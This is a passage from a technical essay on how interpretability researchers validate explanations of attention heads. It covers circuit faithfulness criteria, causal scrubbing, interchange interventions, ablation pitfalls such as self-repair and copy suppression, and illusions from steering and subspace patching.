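The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

A circuit can meet this criterion and still leave out much of what the model uses. If two separate sets of heads can each do the whole job, either set looks faithful without the other. Wang and colleagues therefore added completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads:

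$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

The problem appears when $K$ is one of the two duplicate sets. Removing $K$ breaks a circuit that contains only that set, while the full model still performs the task using the other.

Minimality excludes heads that contribute nothing. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads whose removal makes $v$ important:

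$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K$$

For example, the circuit's logit difference was 1.01 with three of the four S-inhibition heads removed, and 0.24 with all four removed. This drop of 0.77 is 22% of the full model's logit difference, so the last head clearly belongs in the circuit. For the weakest backup heads, the corresponding figure was only about 1%.

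The circuit did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. They then searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, and found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the circuit's entire score. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not explain why these combinations mattered. A simpler circuit of 13 heads was at least as faithful as the full circuit of 26, with a gap of 0.1. Removing random sets or whole classes showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the search found similarly large gaps in both. Faithfulness alone was therefore no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

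These criteria also conflict, because adding heads to fill gaps in a circuit makes it more likely that some of them are unnecessary. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies how models learn from examples to give sums that are one too high, reports a circuit that does not fully meet faithfulness or completeness and attributes the difficulty partly to this conflict. Published circuits can also be larger than necessary. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits it examined had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

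The 87% figure covers only the choice between two names. GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that it completes the sentence correctly in only 79.7% of cases. The figure also compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 1 and 5, the circuit gets a perfect score even though it matches the model on neither prompt.

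Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs working normally throughout the circuit tests. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the full model's logit difference negative (−1.1), so the heads can't do the task alone. The 26 heads therefore don't meet the standard of some researchers, who reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output (*Mechanistic?*, 2024).

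### Testing the algorithm as well as the parts

All three criteria concern which heads a circuit includes, so a circuit could satisfy them even if the researchers had misunderstood what its heads do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. The difference matters in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research groups analysed the same algorithmic task and produced contradictory explanations that both appeared valid for the same model.

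Some of Wang and colleagues' other experiments do test what the heads carry. They proposed that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. They then replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals had changed. The resulting logit differences were:

| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
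|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other person's name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer "John", while reversing the name alone only weakens its preference for "Mary". A simple sum describes all six results fairly well:

$$LD \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 going down the table. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. The researchers fitted the formula to these same results, so it summarises them and doesn't independently confirm the account. The experiment still supports a specific claim about what the heads carry, which removing the heads could not do.

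If the model discards whichever name appears twice, as the account claims, mentioning Mary a second time should make it fail more often. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the rate was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although the researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account did not cover.

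### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a general procedure for testing claims of this type. If a hypothesis correctly identifies the information a component uses, replacing all the other information should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the procedure as covering both the information at every part of a model and how the model combines it.

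Suppose a researcher hypothesises that a certain head contributes to event ordering only by passing on the word "before" or "after". To test this, the researcher runs the model on a "before" question and replaces the head's output with its output on another "before" question, chosen at random, which may concern other events and have a different answer. The researcher also replaces the outputs of components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with their outputs on random questions of either type. If the head passes on only the time word, the model should answer as well as it did without the replacements. If the head also carries information about which event came first, the replacement will often mislead the model, and performance should drop.

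The procedure can catch a wrong description of the parts even when the list of parts is correct. However, a vague hypothesis passes easily. If the researcher allows that the head might use everything in the question, the only permitted replacement is the head's output on the same question, which changes nothing. A head that does nothing would also pass, because replacing its output never changes the answer. A convincing test therefore also needs replacements that should change the answer, such as the head's output on an "after" question.

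### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction tests predictions about both kinds of replacement. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches each of its intermediate quantities to a location in the network, and checks whether changing a quantity has the same effect on the output as changing the activations at the matching location. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$ at a location $L_1$ and then adds $z$.

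An interchange intervention uses two inputs. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6). The researcher patches the activation at $L_1$ from the source run into the base run. According to the hypothesis, this activation represents 4 + 5 = 9. The network should then add the base's own 3 and output 12. Other possibilities lead to different predictions:

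| What $L_1$ really carries | Output after the interchange |
|---|---|
| The sum $x + y$ | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| Only $x$, while $y$ takes another route | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| The total $x + y + z$ | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

A single output of 12 could be a coincidence, so the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. With single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs. For language, researchers can test only a sample of the pairs.

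The operation itself is activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later paper on the theory, treats both ordinary and path patching as forms of it. What causal abstraction adds is an algorithm that fixes in advance what the output should be. In event ordering, suppose the base question is "Is A before B?", with A the earlier event, so that the answer is "Yes". The researcher takes a head's output from the question "Is C after D?" and inserts it into the base. Two versions of the source question are enough to separate three hypotheses about the head:

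| What the head carries | Prediction if C came first (source answer "No") | Prediction if D came first (source answer "Yes") |
|---|---|---|
| The time word | "No" | "No" |
| Whether the first-named event came first | "Yes" | "No" |
| The finished answer | "No" | "Yes" |

An experiment with only the first version could not distinguish a head that carries the word "after" from one that carries the answer "No".

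Geiger and colleagues applied the method to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in complicated ways. A model based on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time, and an LSTM was right 46% of the time. The interchange experiments indicated that the BERT model partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results. The LSTM showed no such structure. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have tested the wrong locations. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges this limitation.

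### Predicting the size of an effect

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition based on numerical predictions. It applies to attributions, which assign a score to each part of the input or each internal concept according to its contribution to the output. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict how much an intervention will change the output:

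$$|\Delta \ell_y - \widehat{\Delta \ell}_y| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of an output token $y$, $\widehat{\Delta \ell}_y$ is the change the scores predict, and $\xi$ is the tolerance. If the scores predict a fall of 1.2 and the logit falls by 1.0, the attribution passes with a tolerance of 0.3 and fails with one of 0.1. The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the intervention. Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked words, so replacing a word with the mask gives it a kind of input it saw in training.

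Stating a tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had recommended, and validity addresses activations that a model never produces by itself. But validity would exclude most experiments on heads if applied literally, because ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to receive one head's output from another prompt. For existing models, it seems more reasonable to treat validity as a matter of degree too.

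Agreement can also be too easy. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the measured change in the logit when the mask replaces that word, so the scores are correct by definition for the removal of single words. Predicting the effect of removing several words together would be a harder test.

An explanation can also make correct predictions but give a misleading description. In an example from the same paper, an internal variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. The attribution may correctly predict the effect of changing the variable, even though the label is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues therefore treat causal faithfulness and semantic faithfulness (the accuracy of the human description) as separate requirements. Similarly, a researcher who correctly predicts the effect of removing a "time-word" attention head may still be wrong about what information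 it carries.

### When a part belongs to a mechanism

Philosophers of science had considered a similar problem in biology. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. For example, if a brain region is part of the mechanism for memory, damaging it should impair memory, and giving someone a list to memorise should change its activity.

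Ablating an attention head tests the first direction. Testing the second requires comparing the head's activity on event-ordering questions with its activity on other prompts. This comparison would exclude a head that writes the same vector whatever the text is about, even if setting its output to zero ruined the model's answers. Nearly any change to a prompt alters the output of many heads in a transformer, so the second direction is a weak requirement unless the prompts are closely matched, for instance when both name the same two events and only one asks about their order.

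Even a part that passes in both directions may have an unknown function. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) criticises interpretability studies for treating the location of causally relevant components as a full explanation. Neuroscientists had long known which parts of the brain are involved in processing speech, but they understood those parts better only after proposing computational steps that each might perform.

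Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work that come closer to testing function. An activation represents a property if it contains information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if an intervention can make the activation misrepresent the property. The first two conditions resemble the two directions of Craver's test. If a head supposedly carries the time word, a simple classifier should distinguish "before" from "after" using the head's output, and removing that information should make the model's answers worse. The third condition requires that inserting the head's output from an "after" question makes the model treat a "before" question as if it contained "after". Researchers need to choose the source question carefully because, as the interchange example shows, a head that carries the finished answer could produce the same change.

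The criteria compare as follows:

| Criterion | What it tests | What can pass it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether people find the explanation convincing | A description of how people would do the task |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the model loses confidence without the chosen words | Words whose removal merely makes the text strange |
| Sufficiency | Whether the chosen words alone support the prediction | One of several pieces of evidence that the model uses |
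| Circuit faithfulness | Whether the circuit alone matches the model's average score | One of two duplicate circuits, or a circuit whose errors cancel |
| Completeness | Whether circuit and model respond alike to losing the same heads | A circuit whose gaps appear only in sets that nobody tested |
| Minimality | Whether each head matters after some other heads are gone | A head that matters only in a damaged circuit |
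| Causal scrubbing | Whether behaviour survives the replacement of supposedly irrelevant information | A vague hypothesis, or a specific one about a head that does nothing |
| Interchange interventions | Whether swapped activations produce the outputs that an algorithm predicts | A different algorithm that makes the same predictions for the tested pairs |
| Agreement and validity | Whether scores predict the size of effects in situations familiar to the model | A correct prediction with a misleading label |
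| Mutual manipulability | Whether part and behaviour each change when the other does | A part that really is involved but has a different function |

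## What does removing a head show?

Removing a head directly tests whether the model's performance depends on it, which attention maps don't show. If the model does worse on the same prompts without the head, the removal must have caused the drop, because nothing else changed. Kadem and Zheng base their case for intervening on heads largely on this argument, and they consider ablation the strongest available method for validating explanations of how a model works internally.

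Supporters of head removal cite results that attention maps could not have provided. Voita and colleagues removed 79% of the 48 heads in a translation model, and it lost no more than 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Some of the dispensable heads had readable attention patterns, and some of the critical ones did not. Basile and colleagues removed heads that they had linked to countries, and the model got worse at geography questions but kept its accuracy on other topics. Such selective damage is some evidence of what the heads do, as well as that they matter.

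How much removing a head shows depends on details that researchers rarely check. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) checked several of them in GPT-2 small, and each check changed the conclusion.

### Removing the wrong thing

Researchers usually switch off a head with a hook, a small piece of code that changes numbers as they pass through the model. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers, and the output matrix then combines the 768 numbers from a layer's twelve heads. While auditing existing code, Huang found a hook that acted after this step and set 64 of the combined numbers to zero. Each of those numbers can contain contributions from all twelve heads.

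A layer with two heads that produce one number each is enough to show the problem. Suppose the first head produces 3 and the second produces 1:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1 & 2\\ 1 & -1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3\\ 1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5\\ 2\end{bmatrix}$$

Removing the first head means replacing the 3 with 0, which gives (2, −1). The misplaced hook instead sets the first number of the original result to zero, which gives (0, 2). This deletes part of what the second head wrote and keeps part of what the first head wrote.

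Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt listed four common words, then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty hook had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The faulty hook still gives a plausible top five, so a researcher could easily miss the mistake. Nobody knows how many published results it affects.

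The effect of a correct removal can also go unnoticed if it is measured by accuracy. GPT-2 small supplied the right word in 99.5% of the copying prompts and got none of Huang's comparison prompts, which were simple additions, right. Accuracy on the additions was already zero, so no removal could lower it. On the copying prompts, a removal might cut the probability of the right word from 0.60 to 0.35 without changing accuracy, as long as every other word stays below 0.35. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which can fall in both cases.

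### Comparing the chosen heads with others

With the correct hook and this measure, Huang removed each of the 144 heads separately on half of the copying prompts and selected the five with the largest effects. Huang then measured those five heads on the other half of the prompts. Heads selected this way rank highly partly by chance, so measuring them on the same prompts would exaggerate their importance.

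On the new prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with two controls. The first averaged the effects of five heads drawn at random from the whole model, and repeated this for 1,000 draws. The second drew heads from the same layers as the chosen five, because a head in an early layer can affect everything after it and may do more damage for that reason alone. The average drop was 0.029 for the random heads and 0.051 for the layer-matched heads, and no draw in either control reached 0.412.

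This is good evidence that the model relies on these heads more than on most others for copying, but it doesn't show that they are copying heads. Huang also removed them on the addition prompts and found that the effect on copying was larger by 0.139. About two thirds of the damage therefore also appeared on a task that doesn't involve repeated words. Random sets of heads matched or exceeded this difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078, which is suggestive at best. Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274.

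The heads' location is another reason for doubt. Three of the five are in the model's first layer, but a standard induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer. Those three therefore can't be standard induction heads, although they might prepare information that such heads use. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model, the five selected heads had an average effect of 0.586, of which 0.492 was specific to copying. None of the 1,000 random sets did as well. A removal experiment can therefore support a claim of specificity, but a large effect alone doesn't establish it. Huang used only zero ablation and a single comparison task, in two closely related models, so these results don't show how often specificity fails elsewhere.

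### A removal with a predicted result

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* reports a much more informative removal. The researchers gave Google's Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new sum such as "3+3=". To follow the pattern, the model has to answer 7. After sixteen examples, it followed the pattern in 86% of cases.

The researchers traced this ability to a group of heads that attend from the last equals sign back to the answers in the earlier examples. They proposed that the model first works out the ordinary sum and that these heads then add one. If this is right, the model should still add without them and answer 6. When they removed six of the heads, the model gave the ordinary sum in 100% of cases. Removing six random heads changed very little.

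The method used to remove the heads could have produced this result artificially. The main experiment replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt containing ordinary sums, which might have pushed the model towards ordinary addition. Mean ablation had the same weakness, because its averages came from ordinary sums. Zero ablation inserts nothing from ordinary addition, and it also gave 100% and 0%.

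The proposed explanation predicted a single answer to each sum, and the model gave that answer every time. The prediction could easily have failed, because a damaged model might answer 4, 9 or something that isn't a number. Its success is therefore much stronger evidence than the fall from 86% to 0%, which almost any serious damage to the model could cause.

The model presumably does ordinary addition when it ignores the examples, so the heads might instead carry a general instruction to follow the examples, with the "plus one" coming from somewhere else. To test what the heads contribute, the researchers added their outputs to a prompt that involves no addition, such as "2=2" followed by "3=". One head raised the score of the next number up, another lowered the score of the number itself, and a third raised the scores of all larger digits. The combined output of nine heads, including three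 with weaker effects, amounted to adding one. A general instruction to follow the examples would not obviously have this effect.

The same six heads also matter for addition in base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7. The model seems to approach this task by adding in the ordinary way and then correcting the result. Some sums need no correction, so removing the heads should make the model better at those sums and worse at the rest. The researchers tested 100 prompts of each type:

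| Correction needed | Example in base 8 | Ordinary sum | Right with all heads | Right without the six heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | 93 | 100 |
| Both digits | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | 16 | 0 |
| Last digit only | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | 14 | 0 |

General damage would not have improved the result in the first row. Parts of the mechanism remain unexplained. Adding one is not the heads' only function, since they also help with ordinary addition by favouring the correct sum over the number below it. The researchers found signs that MLPs matter at some positions but did not study them further.

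Event ordering allows a similar prediction. Suppose a head's role is to carry the word "before" or "after" to the end of a yes-or-no question. Without the head, the model should be unable to distinguish "Is A before B?" from "Is A after B?" and should give both the same answer. It would then be right on exactly one question in each pair, for an accuracy of 50%. Random guessing would also give 50%, but the two answers would match in only about half the pairs. The share of matching answers can therefore distinguish a model that has lost the word from one that is guessing, even though their accuracy is the same. The researcher would also need to test unrelated yes-or-no questions, because a model that had started to answer "Yes" to everything would give matching answers too.

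### When removing a head changes little

A removal with almost no effect doesn't rule a head out, because the head may have a backup. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge this problem.

Suppose that head A normally carries the time word, and that head B does so only when A has not. The rest of the model slightly favours the wrong answer. The logit differences might look like this:

| Heads switched off | From A | From B | From the rest | Logit difference |
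|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| A | 0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Removing head A or head B alone has no effect on the logit difference, but removing both lowers it by 4.0 and reverses the answer. The single removals are also misleading about how the model normally works, because they give the two heads the same score even though, of the two, only A contributes in an ordinary run.

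B doesn't have to replace A completely for this to matter. If B supplied 70% of what A did, switching A off would leave a logit difference of 1.8. The model would still answer correctly, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would see no change.

Testing pairs of heads would reveal the problem here, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million groups of three. Gemma-2 9B, with 672 heads, has more than 225,000 pairs. So researchers need some reason to suspect particular heads. One approach is to compare what a head directly contributes to the answer with the effect of removing it.

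### How later components compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They removed whole attention layers, each containing many heads, by replacing the layers' outputs with those from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the removal did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct contribution would do by itself. One would expect it to do at least as much, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers.

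This happened because later components changed their behaviour. In one example, when the researchers removed the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than it normally did. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLPs normally lowered the score of the model's preferred answer, but they lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

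Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could plausibly teach a model to keep spare components. McGrath and colleagues ruled it out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that compensation, or self-repair, also occurs when researchers remove single heads and test the model on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They observed this pattern in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers.

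Self-repair was rarely complete and varied greatly from one word to the next, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head made the model predict the right word more strongly. Rushing and Nanda found no simple rule for correcting for self-repair, such as multiplying every effect by a fixed number.

Some of the repair doesn't involve another component taking over at all. Before the model computes its logits, a normalisation step divides the final vector by a number that depends on its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter, and the model then divides by a smaller number. Suppose that the correct word has a logit of 15, that the head contributes 0.5 of this, and that the change in length scales everything up by 2%. The new logit is

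$$(15 - 0.5) \times 1.02 = 14.79$$

which is a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation can change the length of the vector especially strongly, which is one more reason to avoid it. Researchers can also hold the scaling fixed during the experiment.

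Another cause is that later neurons often cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this cancellation. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda examined the words that one late head contributed to most. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution.

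Removing a head can have a small effect either because another component was cancelling the head's output or because a backup takes over once the head is gone. In the first case, the head's net contribution in a normal run is small, and the removal measures it correctly. The removal understates the head's normal contribution if a backup takes over. Researchers can tell these cases apart by recording what later components contribute before and after the removal. A backup's contribution goes from small to large, while a cancelling component's contribution goes from negative to closer to zero.

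Cancellation seems to be normal in many models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, most strongly in the first two thirds of the layers. When they deleted a layer's contribution, the next layer often wrote something similar to what was missing instead. They studied layers, not single heads, and they note that the response to a deletion may have a different cause from the reversal. They did not find the reversal in GPT-2, the model used for many of the best-known results on removing heads, so those results may be a poor guide to how newer models respond.

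Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also copy names in ordinary text when no head has been removed, so the term "backup head" can be misleading if it suggests that these heads act only when another fails. They suggest that several heads respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the earliest one usually acts and cancels the signal. Their informal impression was that previous-token heads and induction heads don't have such backups.

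Rushing and Nanda consider this a limited problem for researchers who only want to know which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and they still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. Researchers are more likely to include or omit borderline heads by mistake.

### Heads that work against the answer

Removing a head can also improve the answers, which may suggest that the head is harmful or faulty. Kadem and Zheng give an example from indirect object identification, but they name the wrong head. They say head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small suppresses the right name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it as a name mover, a head that promotes the right name. The two heads that suppress the right name, called negative name movers, are head 7 in layer 10 (10.7) and head 10 in layer 11 (11.10).

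McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does across ordinary text. Their example is "All's fair in love and", where earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable. On the task with two names, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers the logit of "Mary" too, even though "Mary" is the correct answer. The head improves the model's predictions across ordinary text, but someone who studied only the task with two names would conclude that it makes the model worse.

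To measure how much of the head's behaviour this account covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. The head could then lower only the scores of words it attended to, and only when the model was already predicting those words strongly. They compared how much this changed the model's predictions with how much removing the head's direct effect altogether changed them. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect. This removal experiment tests a claim about the head's role, and it would have failed if the head mainly did something else.

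Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also contribute to self-repair. When researchers remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so these two heads have less to suppress. Their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the recovery by later heads. Backup heads instead attend more to the name and raise its score. The two suppressing heads can also compensate for each other. If 10.7 is off, the word it would have suppressed remains a strong prediction, so 11.10 suppresses it more.

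### Several routes to the same fact

Redundancy also affects how models recall facts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied which layers must process a name for a model to complete a sentence such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let a few layers process "Angela Merkel" and gave activations for another person, such as Bill Gates, to the layers in between. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were not needed. They repeated this until skipping any of the remaining layers would lose the answer.

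They then searched again, allowing the process to finish later in the model, and found a different working set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B. In Llama, the original sets had about six steps on average and finished around layer 5, while the alternatives had more than nine and finished around layer 14. For about a third of the facts, they could join the early part of one set to the later part of the other and still get the right answer. Their search did not try every combination, so there are probably more sets than they found.

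These experiments don't show that any particular head has a substitute, because they concern whole layers at the position of the name, and the alternative sets can share layers with the originals. They do support the warning from Joshi and colleagues that a set of components that works may not be the only one. Hochman and colleagues could not tell whether a model ever uses the longer routes when nobody intervenes, or whether these routes are only leftovers from training.

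## If changing a head improves the behaviour, does the head produce it?

Instead of removing a head and recording what the model loses, researchers can strengthen it and see whether the answers improve. Many regard an improvement as confirmation that they have understood the head. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. We have identified a few heads and have an account of what they do.
2. If the account is true, strengthening these heads should improve the behaviour.
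3. Strengthening them does improve the behaviour.
4. Therefore the account is a faithful explanation of how the model produces the behaviour.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion about event ordering has roughly this form, which can be called the argument from control. It is more reasonable to treat the argument as evidence for an account than as proof, because a false account can also predict an improvement. The researchers predicted the result of an intervention that nobody had tried, and the prediction could have failed. An account that only fits attention patterns the researchers have already seen hasn't been tested in this way.

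Barez and colleagues argue more cautiously that if pushing a model's activations in some direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that the corresponding representation causally influences the behaviour. This is a much weaker claim than step 4, because intervening on a head can change a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that head to produce it.

In an event-ordering task, a fixed push towards "Yes" would reduce accuracy on questions whose answer is "No", so an improvement on a balanced set of questions shows that the altered head adds a signal that depends on the prompt. But the head may only be passing on a comparison that the MLPs have made.

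### How much an improvement counts

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the improvement would be if the account were false. Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{improvement} \mid \text{account true})}{P(\text{improvement} \mid \text{account false})}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an improvement is 90% likely if the account is true and 60% likely if it is false. Observing the improvement multiplies the odds that the account is true by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a researcher who began with even odds should now be only 60% confident in it.

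Suppose the researcher also makes the same adjustment to comparable heads, and counts the test as passed only if adjusting the chosen heads improves the behaviour much more. If the claim that the chosen heads produce the behaviour would pass this stricter test 10% of the time when false, and still 90% of the time when true, then a pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine, raising 50% confidence to 90%.

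| Chance of passing if the account is false | Odds multiply by | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 33% |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 75% |

If researchers try changing many heads and keep those that improve the answers, changing the chosen heads will almost certainly improve the answers, whatever those heads normally do. Testing the heads on new prompts would show whether the improvement is repeatable, but not why it happens.

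### Making a model more truthful through a few heads

Steering a selected set of heads became common after Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models repeat fewer popular misconceptions. For each head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector pointing from false answers towards true ones to each selected head's output as the model wrote.

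Li and colleagues' intervention raised the share of truthful answers given by Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. They presented the intervention as a method of control and explicitly did not claim to understand its mechanism inside the model.

Others might still infer that these heads are where the model represents truth. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that inference on Alpaca, using 16 of its 1,024 heads. At first, the results supported it. The selected heads worked much better than 16 random sets of 16 heads given the same method (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many researchers would have accepted this as a good control.

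However, the comparison was unfair to the random heads. The method estimates the direction of the push from the same activations the probes use. If a head's output barely separates true answers from false ones, the estimated direction will be mostly noise, so the push may fail even if a better push at that head would succeed. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to search for the best push at each location. The pushes found this way at the selected heads worked about as well as adjusting the attention output weights throughout the model, but those found at random heads often worked just as well.

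They then adjusted 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the result of adjusting the whole model, and none of those five had an accurate probe. If any of the five had been the only head tested, its success would have looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in that head.

This is strong evidence that improving a behaviour by editing a head doesn't show that the head produces it, but weaker evidence about where the model stores information about truth. Wang and Veitch restricted which heads the edit could change, but let its strength depend on the output of every head in the same layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information from other heads. Editing the selected heads also worked slightly better than editing random ones when the model only had to rank ready-made answers. The selected heads may well carry more information about truth than most,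 as the probes had already suggested, but the improvement in the model's answers adds little evidence for this.

### A successful patch through an unused route

Pushing a head in an artificial direction can give a misleading success, and so can patching, even though patching uses values from a real run. Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, hoping to isolate a single piece of information, but this can also activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

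Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the model uses it. Later components use the second, but it is 0 for every prompt. The component therefore has no influence on which answer the model gives.

A researcher patches from a source prompt with activation $s = (-1, 0)$ into a base prompt with activation $b = (1, 0)$, along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

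$$b + \big((s - b)\cdot v\big)\,v = (1,0) - \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,-1)$$

The second coordinate is now −1, a value that it never has in normal use, and the output changes. The diagonal detects the difference between the prompts through the first coordinate and changes the output through the second. Other patches reveal the problem:

| What the researcher patches | Resulting activation | What later components read |
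|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
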